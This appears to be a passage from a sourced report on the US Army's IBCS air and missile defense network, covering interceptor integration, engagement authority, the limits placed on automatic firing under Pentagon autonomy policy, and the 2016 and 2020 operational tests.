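IBCS also cannot assign weapons outside its network, such as a Navy destroyer's interceptors, even when the destroyer and an Army launcher may both be able to reach the same missile. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, the director of the Missile Defense Agency (MDA) listed "force level engagement coordination" between the services among the capabilities still in development (Collins, 2026). For now, officers have to divide such targets by other means, such as assigned zones, older data links or voice orders.

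### What the interceptor needs after launch

If the operators approve the engagement solution, the operations center sends the launcher the target data and the order to fire. The interceptor then needs course corrections until its own seeker takes over, because the intercept point moves whenever the target turns.

The track has to be accurate and current enough to put the target within the seeker's view, a standard the Army and its contractors call "fire control quality". Suppose a seeker can detect a target 10 kilometers ahead and up to 5 degrees to either side. At that distance, its view has a radius of about 875 meters. A 2 g turn can take a target 980 meters off its predicted path in 10 seconds. If track updates stop for that long just before the seeker starts searching, the target may be outside its view.

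Interceptors find their targets in different ways. IFPC's AIM-9X receives track updates over a data link and then homes in on the target with an infrared seeker. Patriot's newer PAC-3 missiles carry their own small radar. The older PAC-2 missiles home in on ground-radar energy reflected off the target, so a radar of the right type must have the target in view. "Any sensor" therefore probably applies much less fully to PAC-2 than to PAC-3.

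### Patriot interceptors and remote radars

When a Sentinel radar tracks a target that the Patriot radar can't see, course corrections still have to reach the interceptor in flight. In a traditional battery, the Patriot radar sends them over a link called the uplink.

With IBCS, the Sentinels can supply the track while the Patriot radar only transmits the uplink to the interceptor, as long as the interceptor stays within the radar's field of view. This is probably how Patriot was able to engage the low-flying drone in the 2015 test. But if the target comes from behind the battery, the interceptor has to fly outside the uplink's coverage.

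Lockheed Martin, which makes the PAC-3, is developing a separate transmitter for this purpose, Remote Interceptor Guidance-360 (RIG-360). It consists of an antenna array on an extendable mast and a control unit that connects it to the fire control network, according to Lockheed Martin's *Remote Interceptor Guidance (RIG) - 360*, a company briefing. It has no need to detect the target itself. A shot would work roughly like this:

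1. One or more Sentinels measure the target's position and send the data over the network.
2. The operations center updates the composite track.
3. The network carries the guidance data to RIG-360, which transmits it to the PAC-3 in flight.
4. The PAC-3 adjusts its course until its own radar finds the target.

RIG-360 also receives signals from a beacon on the interceptor. These signals matter because guidance depends on the interceptor's position relative to the target, and an error in locating either one will make the correction wrong.

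The RIG-360 can communicate in all directions and with several PAC-3s at once. It would also let a battery keep firing PAC-3s after losing its Patriot radar, provided other radars could still track the target accurately. However, it has to transmit, so an enemy can look for it as well. A battery with only one RIG-360 would have a new weak point on the flank that the Patriot radar can't cover.

Lockheed Martin (2022) announced that a RIG-360 prototype had communicated with a PAC-3 in flight for the first time, during an intercept of a cruise missile target at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to Shephard's *New data link ties Patriot missile into Integrated Battle Command System*, three Sentinels tracked the target, IBCS ran the engagement, and RIG-360 provided the uplink. So remote data from radars that cannot communicate with a PAC-3 was enough for at least one intercept.

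The device was still in development afterward. Lockheed Martin (2023) described a contract to design, build, test and field it. In May 2025 the company finished the first phase of that work, including the first antenna assembly, and received a $114 million contract. Lockheed Martin (2025) expected to complete a dedicated production facility in Texas for the development program in late 2026. On that schedule, ordinary Patriot units are unlikely to have RIG-360 by the end of 2026.

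The LTAMDS radar, which is not yet in general service, offers another solution. It should support both PAC-2 and PAC-3, and it has no blind side, so an interceptor would not leave its view just by flying to the rear. DOT&E describes a planned package that combines it with IBCS and as few as two Patriot launchers. In December 2024 the Army announced that PAC-3s had worked with LTAMDS and IBCS against a ballistic missile target and a cruise missile target, according to Shephard's *US Army advances with the integration of PAC-3 MSE, LTAMDS and IBCS*.

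### Which weapons are connected at the end of 2026?

A successful demonstration does not mean that soldiers can use a weapon with IBCS in the field. Northrop Grumman's list of equipment that has worked with the system includes the British Common Anti-Air Modular Missile (Oxford, 2024, *Integrated Battle Command System enhances threat defense with advanced technology*), which the US Army does not use.

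| Weapon | Connection to IBCS at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Patriot launchers | Connected, in units that have received IBCS |
| IFPC launcher with AIM-9X | Connected in prototypes; full-rate production decision due in early 2027 |
| Second IFPC interceptor | Still in competition and development in July 2026 |
| THAAD | Not connected; software work under way |
| Navy and Air Force weapons | Not under IBCS control; data bridge due in 2027–2028 |

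Patriot launchers were part of the original design, and DOT&E lists them as the only weapons in the system's 2024 baseline. IFPC depends on IBCS for its command and control, so the Army cannot field it as intended without a working connection. That connection was unreliable in 2024, when the IFPC launcher and the operations center had frequent communications faults during simulated missions. IBCS and IFPC took part in another live firing in April 2026, this time with the new Sentinel A4 radar.

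The choice of weapons is therefore still narrow. IFPC is meant to intercept cruise missiles, drones and similar targets. Against a ballistic missile, an American unit with IBCS can choose only among Patriot launchers and the types of Patriot interceptor they carry.

THAAD would change this most. It intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot does, inside or outside the atmosphere, which gives the defense an earlier shot. With both systems on one network, the software could propose a THAAD interceptor first and save Patriot for any missiles that got through.

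Work to connect THAAD to IBCS has moved slowly. After several years without funding for it, the Army planned a trial in February 2024 to see whether IBCS could operate THAAD, and Colonel William Parker told Defense News (2024) that THAAD was on the list of priorities for integration. HigherGov, a government contracting database, includes THAAD in its summary of the Army's fiscal 2026 budget among the additions planned for after IBCS's initial capability. *MDA is disaggregating THAAD to integrate with IBCS in 'big' five-year software project* (Sherman, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the MDA and the Army were going ahead with a five-year project to split THAAD into separate components that IBCS could use. Government analysis had found that this would substantially improve THAAD's performance against sophisticated threats.

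Five years from then would be about 2030. In Defense Daily's *THAAD Will Integrate Into IBCS Faster And Cheaper Than DoD Planned*, Northrop Grumman officials say the work is going faster and costing less than the government expected. They have an interest in saying so, and even they describe the integration as still in progress.

Moving THAAD from the MDA to the Army puts it under the same acquisition chief as IBCS, which may help integration, but the move does not connect their software. The Army already operates THAAD, while the MDA has managed its development and purchasing. Lozano said in July 2026 that the program would move to the Army on October 1, although the two sides were still negotiating the terms. MDA leaders had feared that the Army would give THAAD too low a priority, according to Breaking Defense's *In new timeline, Army set to take full control of THAAD missile program by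 2027* (2026).

THAAD already exchanges data with Patriot by means other than IBCS. Collins describes how the MDA's command network, C2BMC, linked THAAD, Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system during the Iranian missile attacks, and enabled THAAD and Aegis to engage targets using data from remote sensors. Rear Admiral Williams (2023) told the House Armed Services Committee that a separate THAAD–Patriot integration helped crews conserve interceptors. Some of the benefits the Army wants from IBCS are therefore available without it, but IBCS still cannot compare a THAAD launcher with a Patriot launcher and propose one.

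The MDA is building a bridge to connect IBCS with the Navy's CEC and an Air Force command system. Collins expects all three to receive it in 2027 and 2028. At first it will mainly let them share tracks and other data.

*The Days Of Army Air Defense Systems Firing Just One Type Of Interceptor Are Ending* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a growing range of new interceptors for the Army's existing launchers. Lozano also wants a common launcher that can carry PAC-3s, IFPC interceptors and several offensive missiles. Software would then have to choose an interceptor as well as a launcher, and a launcher loaded with offensive missiles would carry fewer interceptors.

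Each new weapon will need its own integration work. Lozano said that little of the Army's equipment is truly "plug and play". Supposedly compatible systems had arrived in Europe and the Middle East unable to work together, he said, and soldiers had to wait while engineers rewrote the software there. The Army now has an integration laboratory with a copy of IBCS at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. Lozano sends companies there to prove that their products can exchange data before he discusses a purchase.

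## Who decides to fire, and what may the software do alone?

IBCS shows its operators a proposed engagement solution, which someone with the authority to order the shot must approve before a launcher fires. That approval can be for one target or given in advance for a certain kind of attack. In 2020 the generals in charge of IBCS said that soldiers would continue to make that decision. Nothing public indicates that this has changed, but it is unclear how much the software may do by itself in a mass attack, when a crew may not have time to approve each shot.

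### From the theater commander to the crew

Air defenders separate two kinds of authority. Identification authority is the right to declare a tracked object friendly, hostile or unknown, and engagement authority is the right to order a target engaged. The soldier who presses the firing control may hold neither and may only be carrying out an order.

The Army's field manual FM 3-01, *U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* (U.S. Army, 2020), separates command of a unit from control of its fire. Army officers command the air defense units, but the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, issues the directives for controlling the units' fire and delegates authority to the people who control it.

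In standard American practice, the joint force commander appoints an area air defense commander, often the Air Force general who also runs the air campaign. This officer's plan sets how units identify aircraft, when they may fire and who may give the order. In a large theater, regional and sector commanders hold part of the authority. An Air Force control center usually directs the air battle from hour to hour, and an Army officer stationed there, the air defense artillery fire control officer, passes its orders to the Army's units. In a Patriot battalion, the order goes from the battalion to a battery, whose officer gives it to the soldier at the console.

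Authority to engage aircraft is held this high because friendly aircraft use the same airspace. A Patriot crew may see an aircraft that does not answer the coded radio query, while the control center knows it is a returning fighter with a broken transponder. Even if the center declares an aircraft hostile, someone with engagement authority must still decide whether to shoot, and may send a fighter to look at it first.

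Commanders usually delegate authority to engage ballistic missiles much further down the chain of command than authority to engage aircraft, often to the battalion or the battery. The defense may have only a few minutes to act, and a missile's path is strong evidence of what it is because no friendly aircraft flies that way.

Asking for permission takes time that the crew may need for a second shot. In the earlier example of a cruise missile 40 kilometers from an airfield, the crew had a little under 110 seconds to fire if it wanted time for a second interceptor after a miss. A 30-second wait for permission would take more than a quarter of that.

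Commanders can save the time by giving some of their orders in advance. FM 3-01 distinguishes positive from procedural measures of control. With positive control, someone identifies a particular track and sends an order about it as events unfold. Procedural control relies on rules that everyone knows beforehand, such as corridors reserved for friendly aircraft. One of the simplest rules is the weapons control status, which has three settings:

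- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defense or on a direct order.
- Weapons tight: crews may fire only at targets identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: crews may fire at anything not identified as friendly.

A commander can choose different settings for different threats, for example "free" for ballistic missiles and "tight" for aircraft. Headquarters can also assign each target to a battery, which air defenders call centralized control. Under decentralized control, the batteries choose their own targets within the rules, and headquarters steps in only to prevent a mistake or to stop two batteries from shooting at the same target.

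People make some air defense decisions hours before the target appears. A crew that fires under "weapons free" is using permission from a commander who has never seen the track. This practice predates IBCS, but software can apply a rule much faster than a crew can, and to many more targets at once.

### From the Patriot control station to the IBCS command post

A traditional Patriot control station usually has a crew of three. The tactical control officer, often a lieutenant, runs the battery's air battle from one of two consoles. An enlisted soldier, the tactical control assistant, works at the other, and a third soldier looks after the radios and data links. The battalion has a similar shelter, the information and coordination central, where a tactical director and an assistant follow the air picture for all the batteries, assign them targets and pass on orders from higher command.

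Long before IBCS, the Army's Patriot air defense system could fire without an operator approving each shot. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator has to act before an interceptor launches. In automatic mode, the computer launches against targets that meet set criteria unless an operator stops it.

The Army does not appear to have published a list of IBCS duty positions at battery or battalion level. The December 2020 edition of FM 3-01 is a poor guide to how IBCS crews divide their work today, because it came out more than three years before the first units from initial production arrived. Patriot positions may not all have direct successors in the new shelter.

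The old Patriot control station becomes an adapter for the radar, so the crew that fights the air battle moves to the engagement operations center. Airforce Technology lists eight to ten people for that center, about three times the crew of a Patriot control station. But that figure may include soldiers who plan, maintain the network or cover another shift, so it does not show that more people check each shot.

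IBCS also makes a battery's command post and a battalion's more alike. Traditional Patriot units have a different shelter for each level, while IBCS uses the same display software throughout. The additional things a battalion crew can do therefore probably depend more on software permissions and commanders' orders than on the crew's equipment.

A Patriot tactical control officer directs only the battery's own equipment, but an IBCS crew may be able to direct one battery's launcher using a track from the radars of two others. Because the network allows many such combinations, someone has to set rules for which operations center may fire which launcher, and against what. The Army has not publicly explained how it does this.

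### What the generals said in 2020

The most detailed public account of how IBCS divides the decision to fire between soldiers and software comes from an interview Rasch and Gibson gave Breaking Defense around 2020. Rasch's office was developing the system, and Gibson led the Army team that set priorities for modernizing air defense.

The algorithms recommend which weapon to use against which target, but only a human can authorize the weapon to fire. The article allows one exception, in which operators may define certain high-pressure situations where weapons are authorized in advance to fire because humans would react too slowly, such as an attack by dozens of supersonic missiles at once. The criteria would be strictly limited, and a human at the controls could override a fire order at any time.

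The generals were more categorical. "Right now in the system, there is no hands-free mode," Rasch said, adding that the algorithms for one would be easy to develop but were not in the plan. Gibson could not imagine Army air defenders ever letting an operator take their hands off completely. Rasch said soldiers would make the engagement decision, informed by IBCS.

These statements are hard to reconcile exactly. The passage on advance permission is the reporter's paraphrase, while the remarks about a hands-free mode are direct quotations. "Hands-free" may have meant a system that fights with nobody supervising it. In that case, IBCS could lack such a mode and still fire by itself for short periods while an operator watched, much as Patriot does in automatic mode. Alternatively, IBCS may have had no automatic firing at all in 2020, and the reporter was describing something the Army might allow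 later. The article does not rule out either reading. Rasch's comment that the algorithms had yet to be developed fits the second better, but the detail about overriding the computer's fire orders fits the first.

Under either reading, an operator could hardly give the computer more authority than the operator has. If a sector commander has kept the right to order shots at aircraft, a soldier at a console can't pass that right to the software. The criteria for automatic fire would have to come from a commander who holds engagement authority, or stay within what that commander has delegated.

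Such criteria are useful in a large raid, when one operator may not be able to approve every shot in time. Suppose 20 cruise missiles arrive together, all 40 kilometers out, with the same speeds as before, and the operator takes 10 seconds to check and approve each shot. The first ten approvals leave time to fire a second interceptor if the first misses. The next three leave time for only one. After about 133 seconds, a newly launched interceptor can't reach a missile before it comes within 5 kilometers of the airfield, so approval comes too late for the last seven, even if the launchers still have plenty of interceptors.

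The crew could avoid most of this delay without letting the computer choose targets. An operator might look at the 20 tracks, mark them as one raid and approve shots at all of them together. With advance permission, the computer could also fire at a twenty-first track that nobody had looked at. That helps if the track is a missile but could be disastrous if it is a friendly aircraft.

Being able to override the computer is also less useful in a large raid. If the computer fires at all 20 missiles when they are 25 kilometers away, the interceptors arrive about 26 seconds later. An operator who suspects that one of the tracks is a friendly aircraft has an average of 1.3 seconds to check each one. Under the emergency order "hold fire", crews stop shooting and, where the weapon allows it, destroy interceptors already in flight, but someone has to notice the mistake before the order can be given.

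### "Automated engagement" in 2026

In an April 2026 Army article, Williams writes that air defenses and offensive weapons both receive targeting data "for automated engagement or rapid-human decision." Read alone, the phrase seems to go further than the generals did, and could mean that the Army now lets IBCS fire without a human decision.

The context makes that unlikely. The phrase comes from a passage about connecting air defense with long-range artillery and missiles, a connection the Army has prototyped in tests. When a radar detects an enemy launch, IBCS calculates where the missile is going, so that defenders can intercept it, and where it came from, so that offensive units can attack the launcher. Williams does not mention engagement authority or any change in who may order a shot.

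Williams may have meant automatic interception within preset limits, which Breaking Defense had already described, or automatic transfer of targeting data, with a human deciding whether to fire. The wording is too vague to show which, but neither would be a new policy. A description of a prototype is also weak evidence of what soldiers may do with the system in the field.

A commander who accepts automatic fire against an incoming missile has good reason to refuse it against the launcher. The missile carries no crew and will land within minutes if nobody stops it. The launcher usually has soldiers around it, may be near civilians and may already have driven away. Pentagon policy also treats these defensive and offensive uses differently.

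### What the Pentagon's rules allow

That policy is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current public version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

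The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor requires a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision. The word "appropriate" in the policy has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of human judgment varies with the situation. The Army's rule that a soldier authorizes each ordinary IBCS shot is therefore its own choice, and is stricter than Pentagon policy requires.

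The U.S. Department of Defense directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

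Most of what IBCS is known to do fits easily into the semi-autonomous category. The software in such a weapon may find and track potential targets, help identify them, alert the operator to them, prioritize selected targets and time the shot. An operator must decide which targets to engage.

A group of targets has to be a specific one, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general class such as "all cruise missiles." The table applies these definitions to examples of how a system like IBCS might be used. The Army has not confirmed that IBCS can operate in all of these ways.

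| What the operator does | Category under the directive |
|---|---|
| Approves each recommended shot | Semi-autonomous |
| Approves shots at 20 particular tracks together | Semi-autonomous |
| Lets the computer fire at any track that meets set criteria, and watches, ready to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Activates the computer and has no way to stop it | Autonomous, without supervision |

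Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement in urgent cases.

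Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, and neither do some supervised defensive weapons. The exemption for supervised weapons covers local defense against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for normal procedures, as long as an operator supervises and the weapon selects "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. It applies to fixed installations with people in them and to vehicles, ships or aircraft with people on board, and it expressly includes networked defense in which the weapon is not at the installation it protects. That provision suits IBCS because the best-placed launcher may be many kilometers from the airfield under attack.

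The exemption would probably apply if IBCS fired automatically at a salvo of missiles heading for an air base while a soldier watched and could stop it. An automatic strike on the enemy's launcher would not qualify, since it does not intercept an incoming attack. Protecting troops spread out in the open is a harder case, because they are neither an installation nor a platform. Crewed aircraft fit the exemption much less clearly than missiles and drones do, because the directive leaves the meaning of "materiel" to the Pentagon's general dictionary and does not discuss whether an aircraft with a pilot inside counts as a materiel target.

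An exempt weapon still has to meet the directive's other requirements. It needs realistic testing, a legal review, and operators trained in what it can and can't do. Its displays must make clear which actions the system will take, which the operator must take, and how to switch functions on and off. An air defense crew would therefore need to see at a glance whether the computer is currently authorized to fire.

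The weapon also has to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Advance permission that meets this standard might cover only ballistic missiles, in one sector, for the next 20 minutes. Commanders in the field need specific approval to use a weapon in a way the exemptions don't cover.

The directive does not name IBCS, and the Army does not appear to have published which category it puts the system in. IBCS entered formal development in 2009, before the directive was first issued, but soldiers received it after the 2023 revision. The Pentagon's acquisition rules are supposed to require a written record whenever officials decide that a weapon falls under an exemption. If such a record exists for IBCS, it could settle whether the fielded software has an automatic firing mode.

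A weapon's category depends on how soldiers use it as well as what it can technically do. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to strike. Similarly, IBCS could contain automatic-fire software and still operate as a semi-autonomous system if commanders never allow that function.

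### The order to rewrite the directive

In a memorandum dated June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. The memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is a broad White House policy on military and intelligence uses of AI. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 version is the latest one whose contents are known for certain.

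The memorandum describes the new version only in general terms. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. The updated directive must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and commanders remain accountable for meeting legal obligations. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, discusses a policy that places accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators. Horowitz used to run the Pentagon office responsible for the directive.

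A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of changing the rules quickly. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

Congress may also write some of the rules into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included them in its draft of the annual defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would make the existing review process a legal requirement. Autonomous weapons would have to let people supervise them and intervene or end an attack, and would have to record the data and logic used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

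For IBCS, the record-keeping requirement might matter more than the supervision requirement, since the generals have already promised an operator who can override the system. A log of what the software recommended, and why, would help investigators reconstruct a mistaken shot. The draft also has DOT&E check that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

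### Does AI choose the targets?

There is no public evidence that AI ranks threats or recommends shots in the version of IBCS that soldiers now use. Breaking Defense reported that the 2020 algorithms were not AI, and Williams's April 2026 article does not mention AI. Northrop Grumman's plan to improve the AI features of IBCS suggests that some exist or are in development, but it does not show what they do. It is also unclear whether Raid Hunter, another Northrop Grumman product, helps rank threats or choose weapons for IBCS units in the field.

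Adding AI would not by itself change IBCS's category under the 2023 directive. The system would remain semi-autonomous if a neural network ranked the threats and an operator still selected the targets. A weapon with no AI would be autonomous if simple code made it fire at every fast, descending track.

But AI would add other obligations. The U.S. Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that an AI system is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of how it works, and people must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Changes to the software after initial operational testing, which IBCS finished in 2022, also need suitable testing. That would include a new automatic firing mode, whether or not it used AI.

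An AI ranking could greatly affect the outcome even if an operator had to approve every shot. In the raid of 20 cruise missiles, the operator had time to approve only 13 shots, so the order of the list determined which seven missiles got through. If the software ranked a decoy near the top and a real missile at the bottom, the operator could approve each recommendation correctly and still lose the airfield. The same is true of conventional software, but engineers can usually trace a conventional rule more easily than a neural network's output.

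### When a unit loses contact

A unit that loses all contact with higher headquarters can keep fighting. American doctrine calls this "autonomous operation", and the unit's commander takes full responsibility for controlling its weapons and engaging hostile targets. Its soldiers still make the decisions. "Autonomous" here means that the unit is cut off from headquarters, not that it uses autonomous weapons.

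The commander must still follow the rules of engagement, the law of war, and the air defense plan's instructions for this situation. A plan might let an isolated battery keep firing at ballistic missiles but fire at aircraft only in self-defense, because the battery can no longer ask whether a friendly aircraft is due. The actual rules differ between theaters, and commanders generally keep them secret.

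If only the data link fails, the crew may still be able to ask for instructions by radio. Voice messages take longer and carry much less information, so headquarters may rely more on fixed corridors and standing orders. An aircraft that headquarters identified as friendly before the link failed is still considered friendly, but the crew has to allow for not receiving that information about aircraft that appear later.

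With traditional Patriot equipment, the unit that can fight alone is easy to identify. A control station that has lost contact with its battalion still has its own radar, its launchers and an officer in charge. In an IBCS unit, it depends on where the network breaks:

- If an operations center loses contact with headquarters but keeps its connections to radars and launchers, its crew can still fight under whatever authority the plan gives it.
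- If a launcher loses its connection to every operations center, the soldiers beside it have no track to shoot at, whatever authority they hold.
- If the network splits into two parts, each with an operations center, both crews may be able to fight, but neither can be sure what the other is shooting at.

The third case is the hardest for the chain of authority. Suppose a battalion has told Center A to handle missiles from the north and Center B to handle those from the east. A missile then approaches from the northeast after the two centers have lost contact. Both may fire, which wastes interceptors, or each may leave the target to the other. A plan can prevent this by drawing an exact boundary or by naming one center to take over when contact fails. The Army has not published its procedure for IBCS or explained how the software decides which center controls a launcher that both can still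 reach.

A break in the network can also affect advance permission to fire. If headquarters allowed automatic fire for 20 minutes and the link failed after five, the software could keep applying the permission for another 15, although headquarters might have since learned that friendly aircraft were on their way. The 2023 directive requires designers to reduce the risk of unintended engagements from failures, including those caused by degraded communications, but it does not specify whether a permission should lapse when contact is lost. A commander could let it lapse for aircraft but continue for ballistic missiles, which have no pilots aboard.

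## What happened when soldiers operated IBCS in the 2016 and 2020 tests?

The Army has run two limited user tests of IBCS, which are small operational tests held before the decision to start production. The first, in spring 2016, went so badly that the Pentagon delayed production. The second, in summer 2020, went well enough for production to begin, although IBCS still reacted too slowly to some fast targets and misclassified others.

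DOT&E published detailed figures for the 2016 test but put most of its findings on the 2020 test in a classified report. Much of what outsiders know about the 2020 test therefore comes from the Army and Northrop Grumman.

### Frozen screens and false tracks in 2016

The 2016 test ran from March to May at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and Fort Bliss in Texas. DOT&E describes three phases, in which soldiers kept the system running through three 72-hour periods, took part in two missile flight tests, and fought simulated battles with computers feeding artificial data to real IBCS equipment.

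At least one of the flight tests was a clear success. On April 8, soldiers used tracking data from Sentinel and Patriot radars to destroy a ballistic missile target with a PAC-3 interceptor and a cruise missile target with a PAC-2, according to Northrop Grumman's *Ground-breaking integrated battle command system proves "any-sensor, best-shooter" capability* (2016). The central idea of IBCS worked during the same test in which its software kept failing. But a flight test lasts only minutes, so it can't show whether the system would keep running for the days that an air defense unit has to stay ready.

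In the longer runs, operators' workstations lagged and froze during missions. The median repair took about 13 minutes. A cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second covers about 195 kilometers in that time. DOT&E warned that a gap that long could lead to several failed engagements and the loss of the sites the unit was defending.

False tracks around a lone target aircraft cluttered the screens for most of the 72-hour phase, and operators often struggled to find the objects that mattered. Crews also lost radars and launchers when the relays serving them failed.

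Crews also could not coordinate effectively with the people who held engagement and identification authority. DOT&E blamed immature software and the system's limited ability to work across several levels of command. This may have been the most serious failing, since a crew often cannot fire without approval from a higher headquarters.

Some of the trouble came from poor preparation. In surveys, 40 percent of operators cited poor training on the system, a category that covered training time, documentation and lesson plans. The technical manuals were incomplete or inadequate. Better training would probably have helped crews deal with cluttered screens, but not frozen ones. Problems with both the software and the training meant that testers could assess operators only on basic air defense missions.

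Two generals later described the test as an even greater failure. In Defense News' *Army missile defense battle command system takes out cruise missile threats* (2020), Gibson says that the Army "didn't even get through phase one". Lieutenant General Dan Karbler, who oversaw the Army's test command in 2016, says the system was too unstable for testers to collect any good data. These statements seem to conflict with DOT&E's account, in which the Army completed the test and gathered enough data for reliability figures. DOT&E's account is probably more accurate because it dates from 2016, while the generals were speaking four years later and contrasting the old software with the new.

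### How often did the system fail?

DOT&E estimated that the system had a 6 percent chance of running for 72 hours without a system abort, a failure serious enough to end the mission. The requirement was 90 percent.

These percentages are easier to interpret as an average time between aborts. If aborts happen at a constant rate, the chance R of running for t hours without one is

R = e^(−t/M),

where M is the mean time between aborts. Solving for M gives

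M = −72 / ln 0.06 ≈ 26 hours for the system in the test,

M = −72 / ln 0.90 ≈ 683 hours for the requirement.

The system therefore had to become about 27 times more reliable. A mean of 26 hours between aborts implies about eight aborts over the three 72-hour periods (216 hours), whereas a system that met the requirement would average about 0.3. Eight is a small sample, but chance alone could hardly explain a gap that large. These estimates assume a constant abort rate, which may not hold because software may fail more often after running for a long time or when handling many tracks.

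DOT&E published two other reliability figures that are easy to confuse with this one.

| What DOT&E measured | Result | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time between system aborts, before the test | 6 to 8 hours | 31 hours, to enter the test |
| Chance of 72 hours without a system abort, in the test | 6% (about 26 hours between aborts) | 90% (about 683 hours) |
| Operating time of an engagement operations center without a failure that makes operations ineffective | up to 16 hours | 446 hours |

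The 6-to-8-hour figure describes the system as of early February 2016, a month before the test began, although Breaking Defense's *Crunch Time For Army Missile Defense Network, IBCS* attributes it to the test. At 8 hours between aborts, the chance of a clean 72-hour run would be about 1 in 8,000, far below 6 percent. The difference does not prove that the software improved in a month, since the earlier measurements may have used different equipment and workloads.

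The third row covers a different kind of failure. An operations center could stop working effectively without bringing down the whole system, particularly if another center could take over. That would explain how one part could fail more often than the whole.

The Army knew before the test that the system was not ready. The system had 32 open problem reports in the two most severe categories, and its mean time between failures fell far short of the 31 hours required to enter the test. Even a system that met that requirement would have only about a 10 percent chance of running for 72 hours without a failure. DOT&E had warned that the system was too immature for a production decision, but the Army went ahead with the test.

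### What changed before 2020

In July 2016 the Army tested software version 3.2.1, the first attempt at a repair, and found numerous deficiencies. The production decision went on hold the following month. Northrop Grumman still maintained that the 2016 results proved the design was sound, while an Army spokesman called unexpected results "not uncommon" outside a controlled environment, according to Defense News' *Army falls behind with new anti missile command system* (2017).

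By April 2017 Northrop Grumman had completely redone the user interface, and engineers were running the software for days at a time to look for crashes. Company manager Rob Jassey said the 2016 test was the first time anyone had seen the whole system together, according to Breaking Defense.

Soldiers then tried the new version in smaller events. In August 2017 they finished a first round of testing with a 72-hour endurance run at Fort Bliss. In October they took IBCS to a Marine Corps exercise at Yuma, Arizona, that included many aircraft and electronic attack. They exchanged data over Link 16 with a Marine air operations center there, an exchange first attempted in the 2016 test. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2018) concludes from these events that the software was "mature and stable". That conclusion was optimistic, because even if the endurance run was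 free of aborts, a system that averaged only 104 hours between aborts would complete a 72-hour run without one half the time.

In December 2017, a new Pentagon plan revised the reliability standard for completing development. Congress also directed the Army to use agile software development on IBCS, with frequent small updates instead of one large release about once a year. In C4ISRNET's *Major missile defense command system heads toward a critical test* (2019), Gibson says the requirements did not cause the 2016 failure: "Really, it was a stability issue."

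DOT&E found that software version 4.5, which entered testing in April 2019, was more stable than the version soldiers had used in 2016. The Army had also redesigned the hardware. That August, operators used two Sentinels to track a drone imitating a cruise missile beyond the Patriot radar's coverage, and hit it with one PAC-3 near the limit of the interceptor's range. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, which reproduces DOT&E's findings, adds that operators saw abnormal behavior while setting up and starting the launcher. The shot is still good evidence that IBCS can use the missile's full range.

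Soldiers started training earlier for the 2020 test than for the 2016 one. The 3rd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery Regiment, a Patriot unit from Fort Bliss, received IBCS in August 2019, almost a year before its test. The battalion had to work out its own procedures. Colonel Tony Behrens, who represented the system's users in the Army, called them "vastly different" from those of existing Patriot units.

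### Two drones and two interceptors

The second limited user test ran from July to September 2020, after the pandemic delayed it by two months. More than 500 soldiers took part, according to *Army system successfully completes second missile intercept test* (Suits, 2020). The best-documented event is the live firing at White Sands on August 13.

The soldiers had the network described earlier, with two Patriot radars, two Sentinels, three launchers and seven relays within 50 kilometers. Roque, citing Colonel Phil Rottenborn, the Army's project manager, counts four operations centers, two for batteries and two for battalions. Breaking Defense's *IBCS* (2020) and Northrop Grumman count only one battalion center, for a total of three. The sources do not explain the difference, but Rottenborn's figure is probably better.

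Two MQM-178 Firejet drones stood in for cruise missiles. They flew low and close together through a mountain range, maneuvering, and by design, debris obscured the second one. Sentinel radars placed well ahead of the launchers detected them early. A jammer disabled one of the seven relays.

IBCS merged the radar data into a composite track for each drone and calculated how to engage them. According to Northrop Grumman's release, carried in Defense Advancement's *U.S. Army Intercepts Multiple Targets using Northrop Grumman Integrated Battle Command System* (2020), the system then presented its engagement solutions to the soldiers, who carried them out. They launched two PAC-3s, one at each drone, and both hit.

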